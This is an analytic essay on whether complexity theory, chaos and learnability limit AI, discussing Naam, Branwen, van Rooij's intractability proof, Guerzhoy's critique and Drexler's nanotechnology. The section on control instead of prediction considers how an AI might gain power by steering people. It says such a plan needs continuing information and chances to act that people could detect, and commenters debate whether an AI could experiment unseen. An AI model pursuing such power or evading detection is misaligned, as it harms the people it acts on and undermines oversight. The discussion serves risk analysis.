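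*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 classical planning tasks, including block puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and accepted any valid plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best specialised planning program solved 234. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often used the simple method of unstacking everything first. It still solved 231 tasks when the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string. The specialised programs were still much better at finding the shortest plans and needed far less computing power.

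GPT-3.5, released in 2022, solved none of these tasks. Planning has been PSPACE-complete all along, so its complexity class cannot explain why the earlier model failed and the later ones succeeded.

Hidden information is also less of an obstacle in some cases than in others. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, unless some complexity classes turn out to be equal, no fast method can guarantee even a policy close to the best one for every problem with hidden information. But *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich and colleagues, 2022) gives a much faster method for problems in which observations are informative enough. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) weakens that condition, requiring only that a guess of the hidden state from a single observation has at least some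 fixed chance, $\rho$, of being right, whatever the state is.

If each guess has a $\rho = 20\%$ chance of being correct, the chance that 31 guesses in a row are wrong is below 0.1%. With a record of when the last correct guess occurred, a planner could discard everything before it. Without that record, it can keep a running estimate of the probabilities, which takes much less memory than the full history. The time required then grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$. For $n = 100$ and a billion steps a second, $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps take about five and a half hours, while $2^n$ steps take about 40 trillion years.

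Dobson and colleagues point out that people can often observe a system better even when they can't change it. Parents who can't tell whether a baby is hungry can measure how much milk it drinks. In the same way, an AI with better sensors or more records could turn a hard planning problem into an easier one.

### Naam's argument against runaway AI

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam used complexity in 2014 to argue against an intelligence explosion. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, his published debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, he says he is completely convinced that people could in principle build machines more intelligent than themselves, but he argues that each improvement would be harder than the last. For NP-hard problems, he says, exponentially more computing power yields only something like linear progress.

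Naam's main example in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* is chemistry. Calculating exactly how a molecule behaves takes so much computation that chemists hardly ever try, and even their fastest approximations take time that grows with the square of the number of particles. Naam suggests that designing a mind might be similar. In the original version, he concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

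That figure is a mistake, since the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent. Naam had divided by the square root of two when he should have multiplied. In his corrected post, the successor is 40% more intelligent than its designer, the next one is 19% more intelligent than that, and so on, until intelligence levels off at twice that of the original AI.

The corrected argument still depends on the resources available to each AI. Suppose that designing an AI with ability $I$ takes $I^2$ units of work, and that a team with ability 1 does four units a year. In a year, the team builds an AI with ability 2, which works twice as fast. The table shows what happens next under three assumptions.

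| | Each AI designs from scratch for a year | Each AI improves the existing design | Computing power also grows with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Third AI | 3.4 | 5.1 | 10 |
| Fourth AI | 3.7 | 6.8 | 22.4 |
| Long run | levels off at 4 | rises by about 2 a year | more than doubles every year |

The first column reproduces Naam's corrected figures. In the second, each AI builds on the work already done, as engineers normally do, and progress never levels off. In the third, a more able AI also has proportionally more computing power, perhaps because it earns money or designs better chips, and growth is exponential. Difficulty rises with the square of ability in all three columns, so that assumption alone does not rule out a runaway process.

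*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a similar split. With fixed hardware, software progress accelerates if the returns to research are above a certain threshold and slows if they are below it. In the model behind the second column, growth would accelerate only if each doubling of ability took less than twice as much work as the one before. With quadratic difficulty, it takes four times as much. Naam could therefore be right that there will be no runaway on fixed hardware, but that depends on the actual returns to AI research. Nobody can infer those returns from a complexity class, and "designing intelligence" is not defined precisely enough to have one.

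Naam also argues from experience that companies are already more capable than any individual, and that Intel used tens of thousands of people and its own chips to design better chips. Yet the time it took for chips to double in power stayed roughly constant. This is relevant evidence, but a chip company still relied on human engineers who didn't get faster. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, compares the whole question to estimating the number of alien civilisations by multiplying a string of probabilities that nobody knows well.

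Slower improvement could be dangerous too. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes cases in which AI only speeds up progress by some multiple, and warns that capabilities might then improve faster than safety research and society's ability to respond.

### Testing the general argument

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, spells out what someone has to assume to get from complexity theory to the conclusion that AI will have little effect on the world:

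1. Most of what an intelligent agent has to do involves problems in hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves problems only slightly larger than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

The first two assumptions leave out the difference between the worst case and the cases people meet in practice. The travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, is NP-hard. Yet Branwen notes that people have found the shortest route through 85,900 points, even though the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. The software finds a good route, proves that no route can be shorter than a certain length, and raises that lower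 limit until it equals the length of the route found, so it doesn't have to try every route.

Accepting a slightly longer route makes much larger problems solvable. By 2007, people had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. On a 1,000-kilometre delivery round, a gap that size would add less than half a kilometre.

Where a problem comes from is often a better guide to its difficulty than its size or complexity class. Branwen quotes a 2012 result in which a program translated a satellite-planning task into a logical formula with nearly 20 million variables and solved it in 14.5 seconds. The formula was easy because it had structure that the program could use. Cipher designers try to remove all such structure. A formula that encodes the search for a good cipher's secret key may have only 128 unknown bits, yet no existing program can solve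 it.

A faster agent's advantage depends on how steeply the work grows with the problem's size, $n$. Greater speed barely helps if the work grows like $2^n$. If it grows like $n^2$, as in Naam's example, an agent that is a thousand times faster can handle problems about 32 times as large. An agent can also gain an advantage by using better methods or buying more computers. Branwen quotes Scott Aaronson's point that to defeat humanity, robots would only need rules of thumb that worked better than ours, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

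Chess and Go show that a program can beat people at a game without playing it perfectly. Go generalized to boards of any size is at least PSPACE-hard, and nobody knows who would win a perfectly played game on the standard board. Yet in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It only had to play better than Lee, who faced the same complexity. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, had cited computers' success at such games while arguing that hard mathematical problems would always leave work for people, but Branwen points out that these examples are evidence against his argument.

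Games are a favourable test for machines because the rules are fixed and fully known, and a program can easily play millions of practice games. Some real-world tasks, such as winning an election, don't allow that much practice. Games therefore show that computational hardness doesn't protect people from a stronger opponent, but not that an AI could become equally strong at everything.

### When small advantages matter

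The fourth and fifth assumptions are about rewards, which complexity theory doesn't cover. For example, a horse that wins by a nose gets the whole prize. Branwen calculates that the chess program Komodo, as rated in 2016, would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his best. If we treat each game as either a win or a loss, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Much smaller advantages also add up over many games. A player who wins 55% of games will win about 84% of 101-game matches and more than 99.9% of 1,001-game matches.

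Branwen also compares human brains with cat brains. A person has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 113 times as many as a cat, and each additional neuron probably brought less benefit than the one before. Despite these diminishing returns, people became enormously more powerful than cats and have transformed the planet.

How much small advantages accumulate depends on the contest. They matter most when the same contest happens many times, or when the winner can use the prize to win the next one. They matter less when luck dominates, when the losing side can copy the winner's methods, or when both sides gain from cooperating. An argument that AI will have limited effects would be stronger if it relied on these conditions rather than on PSPACE-completeness.

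### Chaos

Chaos is a better reason to expect firm limits. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a measurement of the starting point is wrong by $\varepsilon$, the error after a time $t$ is roughly $\varepsilon e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of error growth. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size $\Delta$, which happens after a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

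When errors grow exponentially at rate $\lambda$, a thousandfold gain in precision extends how far ahead anyone can predict by only $\ln(1000)/\lambda$, or about $6.9/\lambda$, which is about ten times as long as an error takes to double. Suppose each collision on a pool table makes an error in a ball's direction ten times larger. A player who measures everything a thousand times more precisely can then predict only three more collisions.

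The weather is probably even less predictable than this formula suggests. Errors about individual clouds grow much faster than errors about whole storms, so each additional level of detail extends the forecast by less than the last. Meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at roughly two weeks.

The usual replies to arguments from complexity fail for chaotic systems, because errors grow exponentially in typical cases as well as in the worst ones, and they ruin approximate forecasts too. Greater precision extends a forecast very little, since a millionfold gain adds only twice as much time as a thousandfold gain. More computing power doesn't help once measurement error limits the forecast.

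Chaotic systems often still have predictable averages. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a particular day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than on a typical day in January. A casino doesn't know where the roulette ball will land, yet it makes a reliable profit. Chaos is a serious obstacle to plans that depend on a long chain of particular events, but it matters much less for plans that need only the odds.

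### Control instead of prediction

Branwen's remaining reply is that an agent can sometimes control what it can't predict. The physicist Freeman Dyson attributed this idea to a lecture John von Neumann gave around 1950. Von Neumann expected people to predict the weather where it was stable and control it where it was unstable.

A person can keep a broomstick balanced on their palm by watching it and moving their hand, even though nobody can predict which way it will be leaning in a minute. Suppose an error in the angle doubles every second. To predict the angle 30 seconds ahead, someone would need to know it now about a billion times more precisely than the accuracy they want at the end, which takes about 30 extra binary digits. To keep the stick upright, they need only slightly more than one new binary digit each second. Control theorists have proved a general version of this for simple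 unstable systems. When errors grow as $e^{\lambda t}$, the controller must receive more than $\lambda/\ln 2$ bits per unit of time, and any rate above that is sufficient if the corrections are strong enough.

Instability can help a controller because small nudges have large effects. But the controller has to see what is happening, react before the errors get too big, and push hard enough. Weather forecasts have improved greatly since von Neumann's lecture, but nobody can yet steer a hurricane. Steering one would require knowing which small push to give, and the storm releases far more energy than people could use against it. People pose a different problem because they may notice the attempt to control them and resist.

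The need for control also affects which dangerous plans are plausible. Suppose an AI planned to gain power by sending a few carefully chosen messages, having worked out months in advance how everyone would react. This plan would very probably fail, however intelligent the AI was. The AI could instead watch events and adjust, as politicians and generals do, but it would then need a continuing supply of information and repeated opportunities to act, which people might be able to detect or interrupt.

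Readers of *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how much reassurance this offers. One argued that the harder a catastrophic plan is to carry out, the easier it should be to prevent. Another replied that an AI might be able to experiment quickly and with few resources. Both could be right about different plans, because a test on a computer may take seconds and leave no visible trace, while a test of how a country responds to a crisis takes much longer and is hard to hide.

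### Barriers that depend on assumptions

*10 quick takes about AGI* claims that complexity theory says nothing practical about the limits of AI. Cryptography is a good counterexample. A cipher would be useless if most of its keys were easy to guess, so worst-case hardness is not enough, and designers look for problems that are hard for randomly chosen keys. A computer centre testing $10^{20}$ keys a second would need about 100 billion years to go through every 128-bit key. One commenter on the post grants that some ciphers may resist even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would protect anyone.

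An intruder rarely has to break a cipher to get a secret. Branwen lists other methods that the US National Security Agency has used, including stealing keys, tapping the links between data centres and tampering with computers while they were being shipped. A cipher still limits one route to a secret, so an AI might have to use a route that people can guard or monitor.

The security of ciphers also depends on unproved assumptions. If P equals NP, with an algorithm fast enough to use, most modern cryptography fails. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow writes that AI and other advances have brought us to "Optiland", where we get most of the benefits of P = NP but ciphers remain unbreakable. This is possible because programs can learn the structure that useful tasks tend to have and good ciphers lack.

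Complexity theorists disagree about how soon anyone will settle whether P equals NP. Fortnow doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime, whether people or machines look for it. A proof that P ≠ NP has to rule out every possible fast method, including methods that make no apparent sense. He gives the example of a made-up test for groups of mutual friends that looks for two prime numbers $p$ and $q$ and compares the $p$th and $q$th items in a list of numbers calculated from the whole network. The test doesn't work, but a proof has to exclude it and infinitely many others, and he knows of no viable way to do that.

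Scott Aaronson disagrees. In a blog post of November 25, 2026, after a run of AI results in the field, he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof was not far off. Fortnow repeated his prediction in December, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*. The recent AI results are a good reason to doubt predictions based on the slow pace of earlier human progress. The outcome would have limited bearing on AI risk, since both men already believe that P ≠ NP. A proof would make thousands of conditional theorems unconditional, but it would not make any particular problem harder than it is now.

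In October 2026, AI proofs settled two other assumptions, refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proving the Unique Games Conjecture. Golowich and colleagues had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for a lower bound on how fast anyone can plan with informative observations, and Dobson and colleagues note that the same bound carries over to their wider class of problems. The bound still follows from the hypothesis, but after the refutation that Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the hypothesis is no longer a reason to believe the bound. In a blog post that month, *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles made of many rules, each of which links two variables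 so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It says, roughly, that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some assignment satisfies almost all the rules from puzzles in which every assignment breaks almost all of them.

The conjecture matters because it limits approximation as well as exact solution. The maximum-cut problem is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible are cut, meaning that they run between the groups. Assigning each member by coin toss cuts half the links on average. A method from the 1990s does better by representing each member as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and making linked arrows point as far apart as possible. It then divides the arrows with a random plane through the centre. If two linked arrows are at an angle $\theta$, the plane separates them with probability $\theta/\pi$, while their link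 contributes $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ to an upper limit on the best possible cut. The probability is always at least 0.878 times the contribution, so the method achieves at least 87.8% of the best cut on average.

Theorists had already shown that guaranteeing more than 87.8% was NP-hard if the conjecture was true. OpenAI's proof shows that it is true, so accepting an approximate answer doesn't always avoid the difficulty. But this limit is for the worst networks, and programs often do much better on ordinary ones. Everyone an AI competed against would also face the same limit.

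In November 2026 an AI result weakened a third assumption but did not overturn it. Many newer ciphers rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position seems very hard, and cryptographers hoped it would be hard for quantum computers too. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), from the news site The Record, reports that Anthropic published four papers on November 30 with results that an internal version of its model Claude had found. Three of them support the security of certain lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack.

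The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined the attack in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack is a quantum method for some problems on lattices with extra structure, and its running time grows only quasi-polynomially, as in the planning results above. The panel found that it does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards that use structured lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue moving to ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, also assessed the results and said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it remained confident in its standards.

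An assumption of this kind is credible because people have tried to break it and failed. AI systems can now make many more attempts than people ever did, and some will find methods that people missed. Twenty years of failed human attacks are therefore weaker evidence that a capable AI would fail than that another human team would.

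## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

Naam suspected that designing a mind is computationally hard, but he never defined the task precisely enough for anyone to prove it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues define the task precisely. They say they have formally proved that nobody can feasibly create a human-like AI by training it on human behaviour, but the result they proved is not about human behaviour.

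### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has an endless supply of examples. Each example pairs a situation $s$ with something a person might do in that situation, such as a question with an answer. Computers store both as strings of 0s and 1s, and $n$ is the greatest length of a situation in bits. The examples come from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which describes how people behave. Ingenia has to find a program $A$, at most $K$ bits long, for which

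$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n).$$

Here $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ is the set of human-like ones in situation $s$. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like, and $A$ has to beat it by a margin $\epsilon(n)$. Ingenia's method may fail most of the time, as long as it finds such a program with probability at least $\delta(n)$. Both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Suppose the behaviours are "yes" and "no", only one of them is human-like in each situation, $n = 100$ and $d = 1$. Then a program needs to be right only 51% of the time, and the method needs only a 1% chance of finding one.

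Van Rooij and colleagues also make the task easier in other ways. The data contain no errors, Ingenia can use any method that anyone will ever invent, and some program within the size limit is certain to work. They also grant that thinking is a form of computation and that the human-like program might run quickly, so the only difficulty is finding it. Real engineers have messier data and a higher standard to meet, so van Rooij and colleagues argue that if Ingenia's task is infeasible, the real one must be at least as hard. This form of argument is valid, but it requires the idealised task to be no harder than the real one in any respect.

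### The reduction

To show that Ingenia's task is hard, they use a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples that each consist of an $n$-bit string and a label, 0 or 1, along with a promise that one of these is true:

- Perfect: some fast program of at most $k$ bits always gives the right label.
- Chance: no program of at most $k$ bits is right with probability greater than $1/2 + 1/2^{n^{1-c}}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

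The problem is to decide which case holds. With $n = 100$ and $c = 0.1$, the extra term in the chance case is less than one in $10^{18}$, so no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The two cases are very different, yet Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that a closely related learning problem is NP-hard, using reductions that involve random choices. Van Rooij and colleagues take the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance from that work. This hardness means that no fast method can tell the cases apart unless every problem in NP can be solved by a fast method that may make random choices.

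Now suppose Ingenia had a fast training method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method the labelled strings as if they were situations and human behaviours, with $K = k$.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat many times and keep the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if the best score is clearly above 50%, and "chance" otherwise.

With the numbers above, 1,000 runs and 250,000 tests per run would be enough. In the perfect case, each run has at least a 1% chance of producing a program that is right 51% of the time, so the probability that all 1,000 runs fail is at most about one in 23,000. In the chance case, there is no such program to find, and the probability that any of the 1,000 programs scores above 50.5% by luck is about 0.03%. Every step besides training is fast, so a fast training method would give a fast solution to a problem that is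 believed to have none. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

### What they conclude from it

They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind". They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and planning, because each has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. Building the abilities separately wouldn't help, they argue, since anyone who could quickly make and join the parts could quickly make the whole. They call existing systems decoys, and attribute the fact that these often seem human to weak testing.

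They still think computation is useful for studying the mind. Psychologists can use it to state theories exactly, and to reject theories that would require the brain to do infeasible calculations. But they oppose "makeism", their name for the idea that people can build a mind and would understand it by doing so. One of their reasons doesn't depend on the theorem. A computer can sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours or by inserting each item in its proper place, and you can't tell from the sorted list which method it used. Similarly, an AI that behaved exactly like a person might work quite differently from a brain.

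The forecast about the next few decades goes well beyond the theorem, even if the theorem is about the right thing. The theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as $n$ increases without limit, and van Rooij and colleagues don't work out how long the task would take at any particular $n$. They also say that existing AIs don't meet even Ingenia's low standard, which is hard to believe. A random string of five letters spells "Paris" about once in 12 million tries, while any modern chatbot can name the capital of France. They could reply that the standard applies to longer and longer situations, but then no finite test can show that an AI fails it, and the mistakes of current systems aren't evidence for the theorem.

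### The wrong distribution

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto found a more basic problem. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he objects to the step that gives the labelled strings to Ingenia's method, because the method was supposed to learn from human behaviour and the strings needn't have anything to do with people. (*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper, published his critique in 2026.) Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition". Ingenia's method might work on human data and fail on the strings, in which case it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

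The symbol $\mathcal{D}$ has changed its meaning. In the description of Ingenia's task it stands for human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a fast program can generate. Guerzhoy quotes the original paper's appendix, where the method has to work "regardless of the distribution". On that reading the proof can go through, but it shows only that some patterns are easy to compute and infeasible to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. These two sentences are easy to confuse:

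- For every fast learning method, there is a distribution it can't learn.
- There is a distribution, that of human behaviour, which no fast method can learn.

The proof supports the first sentence, but the claim about AI depends on the second. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to declaring a particular logical formula hard to solve because 3-SAT is NP-complete. If each condition in the formula offers only two options instead of three, a fast method can solve it.

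Guerzhoy also shows that the argument proves too much. The proof would work equally well if we replaced human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It would then show that no one can feasibly train a program to classify those photographs, but researchers did so in 2012. He adds a simpler example in case someone insists that they were lucky and the task is intractable after all. The task is to tell pictures with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones. A program can do this by taking an average, but the same proof would imply that no program can feasibly learn it.

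Van Rooij and colleagues' formal definition doesn't include the generality of human abilities, so their proof can't depend on it. This answers the objection they might raise that sorting pictures by brightness is a narrow task, whereas human abilities are general. The argument about a lower bound fails for a similar reason. They made Ingenia's task easier by providing perfect data and a low standard, but harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution. Nobody has shown that Ingenia's task is easier overall than learning from people.

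The closest thing to a defence is that the distributions in the proof aren't completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate them. Guerzhoy says both the paper and van Rooij's public comments suggest this point is important, but he answers that the condition still allows the output of ciphers and strings of gibberish that no person would produce. The original authors do not appear to have published a direct reply to him. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest repeat that training AI up to human-level cognition is intractable, without discussing his objection in the main text.

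### What a repair would need

Guerzhoy doesn't rule out a better proof, but it would need a mathematical definition of "human-like". Framing the proof in terms of learning in general wouldn't avoid this requirement. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that "general learning" has meaning only relative to a distribution of tasks. A proof about human behaviour therefore has to specify what human behaviour is like, which nobody knows how to do precisely.

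A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias. Many image-recognition networks look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs because an ear looks much the same in any corner. The choice of method can matter enormously even when the data are identical. Suppose each example has 100 bits, and its label records whether an odd number of bits in some hidden subset are 1s. There are $2^{100}$ possible subsets, and the usual way of training networks works very badly on this sort of pattern. But the ordinary method for solving simultaneous equations can find the subset from little more than 100 examples.

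*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes a way to get a useful bias from a language model. The model generates short programs that might explain the data, and a checker tests them, which avoids searching every possible program. Guerzhoy grants that people may never find a bias suited to human-level AI, but that would be a fact about engineering, and no one has proved it.

Another possible repair is to find a part of human behaviour that no one can learn to imitate. People can follow complicated algorithms with pencil and paper, including ciphers. For example, a spy could encrypt messages with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers used only once. Nobody without the pad could predict the encrypted messages. But another spy couldn't predict them either, and if the pad is part of the situation, the task is just addition. Guerzhoy says that a proof of this kind must show that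 the unlearnable part is interesting in itself, since anyone can make learning impossible by leaving out crucial information.

An AI also doesn't have to predict the spy's digits to behave like a spy. Fortnow suggests in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that machine learning handles complex systems by using probabilities. A model that can't predict the next digit can still learn that all ten are equally likely.

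Another difficulty with the hardness result is that Perfect-vs-Chance limits programs to $k$ bits, and the reduction works only if Ingenia's program obeys the same limit. An engineer who can use a program much larger than the smallest one that works has an easier problem, which the reduction doesn't show to be hard.

The other difficulty is that P ≠ NP may not make typical learning tasks hard. Hirahara and Nanashima point out in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* that a standard definition of learning requires success on every function in a class and every distribution of examples. Even under this demanding definition, theorists have struggled for decades to derive the hardness of learning from NP-hardness. Theorists use the name Pessiland for a hypothetical world in which NP problems are hard on average but there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard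 to reverse. Hirahara and Nanashima found that a single general method could efficiently solve many learning tasks in Pessiland. They note in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that it is still an open question whether Pessiland can be ruled out.

### Five kinds of sceptical argument

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy sorts arguments that language models will never produce human-level language by the type of limit they rely on:

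1. Uncomputable: no computer can do it. Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem belongs here.
2. Intractable: a computer could do it, but not in a feasible time. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people have to solve the "frame problem", roughly that of working out which of their beliefs matter in a new situation, and this is intractable in general.
3. Unlearnable: a fast enough program exists, but training won't find it from a feasible amount of data. This is what van Rooij and colleagues claim.
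4. Not representable: no model of this type could contain the program. For example, a model that picks each word by counting what has followed the last few words can't add numbers of any length, and some critics think language models are similar.
5. Category error: producing language isn't a computational process at all, so the question of how well a computer does it is misconceived.

He separates claims that something *is* uncomputable or intractable from claims that it *may be*, because only the definite version needs a proof. The distinctions also help show which evidence bears on which claim. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3, released the same year, could do such sums. That counts against their claim about what such models can learn to do, but it doesn't affect their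 other claim, that such a model can't learn what words mean.

Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments are about learnability. LeCun, for example, has argued that intelligent language requires an internal model of the world, which language models lack. Since a large enough network could represent such a model, Guerzhoy thinks the dispute is about whether training on text produces one. His finding partly reflects his rule for classifying arguments, because he treats any claim that a model lacks some mechanism as a claim about learning unless there is a reason not to. The universal approximation theorem also doesn't guarantee that the network would be a practical size, so some of these arguments could be about representation instead. Still, he is right that many of them sound like claims about what is possible in principle but are testable predictions about training.

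### The argument from evolution

Guerzhoy also argues that sceptics who believe the mind is purely physical may beg the question when they assume P ≠ NP. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If P ≠ NP implies that producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or they arose through an exponentially unlikely event. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an event.

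A much easier way out is to deny that producing these creatures was intractable. P ≠ NP concerns the worst cases in a whole family of problems, whereas evolution had to work on only one planet. Guerzhoy made this point against van Rooij and colleagues, whose theorem is about the worst distribution, not the human one. So evolution gives hardly any reason to doubt P ≠ NP, though it does give a reason to doubt the claim that no feasible physical process can produce a mind.

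The history of life also shows that evolution can't have relied on blind search. By one estimate, at most about $10^{40}$ cells have ever lived. That many random tries would be enough to find a design specified by about 133 bits, or 17 bytes, whereas the human genome has about six billion bits. Many other genomes would presumably have done as well, and much of ours may be unnecessary, but 17 bytes is very little. Evolution must have benefited from structure in the problem, with useful intermediate stages it could build on.

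The serious objection is that we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved however rare such planets are, since a big enough universe will contain one somewhere. Our existence is therefore weak evidence that minds are easy to produce. Octopuses and crows are better evidence, because we could have existed without them. Their intelligence evolved largely separately from ours, which suggests that at least some of the steps towards a clever animal aren't extremely unlikely. Human language, however, seems to have evolved only once.

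Evolution also took about four billion years and didn't learn from a collection of human behaviour. Children are a closer comparison because they learn to talk and act like the people around them. By their early teens they have heard perhaps 100 million words, far fewer than a modern language model trains on. They have a head start from evolution, but their genome would fit in about 750 megabytes. This is strong evidence that learning human behaviour is feasible for a learner with the right starting point. However, engineers would still have to find that starting point, and children can also see, touch things and ask questions.

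Even a valid proof that machines can't learn to resemble people would not rule out other kinds of powerful AI. AlphaZero, a program from 2017, became far better than any person at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that learning from human data must lead to human-level AI, but they haven't proved that it can't. He expects that if anyone builds a machine with human-level language, it will be demonstrated before anyone proves it was possible.

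## Molecular nanotechnology as a test case

The argument that molecular nanotechnology was possible came long before any demonstration. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued from known physics that machines the size of large molecules could build things with every atom in its intended place. Experimenters have had forty years to demonstrate such machines. The idea has since become a standard example of what a superintelligence could do to people.

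### Drexler's method

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the assembler, a tiny machine that would hold reactive molecules in position so that they bond where the designer wants. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview, quotes the claim that assemblers could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". The book also said that some things were beyond assemblers, and Drexler has since said that his proposals include no universal assembler, although the quoted claim sounds like a description of von Neumann's constructor with real atoms.

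His technical case is in *Nanosystems* (1992), which describes a desktop factory with molecular conveyor belts, gears and arms, made mostly of diamond-like materials. According to GiveWell's summary of the claims, each device would carry out more than a million reactions a second, and the factory would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. Factories could also double their number in that time. At that rate, a one-kilogram factory could become a billion tonnes of factories in under five days, given enough materials and energy.

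Nobody in 1992 could build the machines Drexler described, so he could not test them. Instead, he made conservative assumptions, like an engineer who assumes that a bridge's steel is weaker and its traffic heavier than they probably are. If calculations show that the bridge would hold under those assumptions, the real one should hold too. Drexler's results are lower bounds in the sense that, if his design works, the best possible machine is at least that good.

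Heat is a good example. An arm at room temperature jiggles, and might put a molecule in the wrong place. *Nanosystems* treats parts like this as springs shaken by heat. At temperature $T$, the tip of an arm with stiffness $k_s$ strays by a typical distance of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{k_s}},$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, $\sigma$ is about 0.02 nanometres, while neighbouring atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart. Suppose a reaction goes wrong whenever the tip is at least 0.1 nanometres out in one particular direction. That would happen about once in two million tries. With an arm twice as stiff, it would happen about once in 500 billion. A modest margin in stiffness therefore brings an enormous gain in reliability, which is why Drexler wanted materials like diamond.

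A safety margin doesn't help with an effect the designer has left out. A factory also needs all its parts to work. If a design rests on 20 independent calculations, each with a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that they all are is only 36%. With two independent options for every part, the chance that every part has a working option rises to 95%. *Nanosystems* does examine several ways to build diamond, but options that share a mistaken assumption will fail together.

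The bounds also apply only to the finished machine. A structure that would be strong when complete can still collapse during construction, as a half-built stone arch does. One chapter of *Nanosystems* sketches a research programme by working backwards from the diamond factory, through smaller and simpler systems, to soft devices in liquid that people might be able to make first. The safety margins in the rest of the book don't cover this sketch.

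### What living cells prove

Some early critics said that heat or quantum uncertainty would wreck any machine this small. Freitas and Merkle, who developed Drexler's ideas further, answer that living cells are full of such machines. A ribosome, for example, makes a protein by joining amino acids one at a time in a specified order. Heat and quantum mechanics affect ribosomes too, so the objection, like Wigner's, would rule out something that exists.

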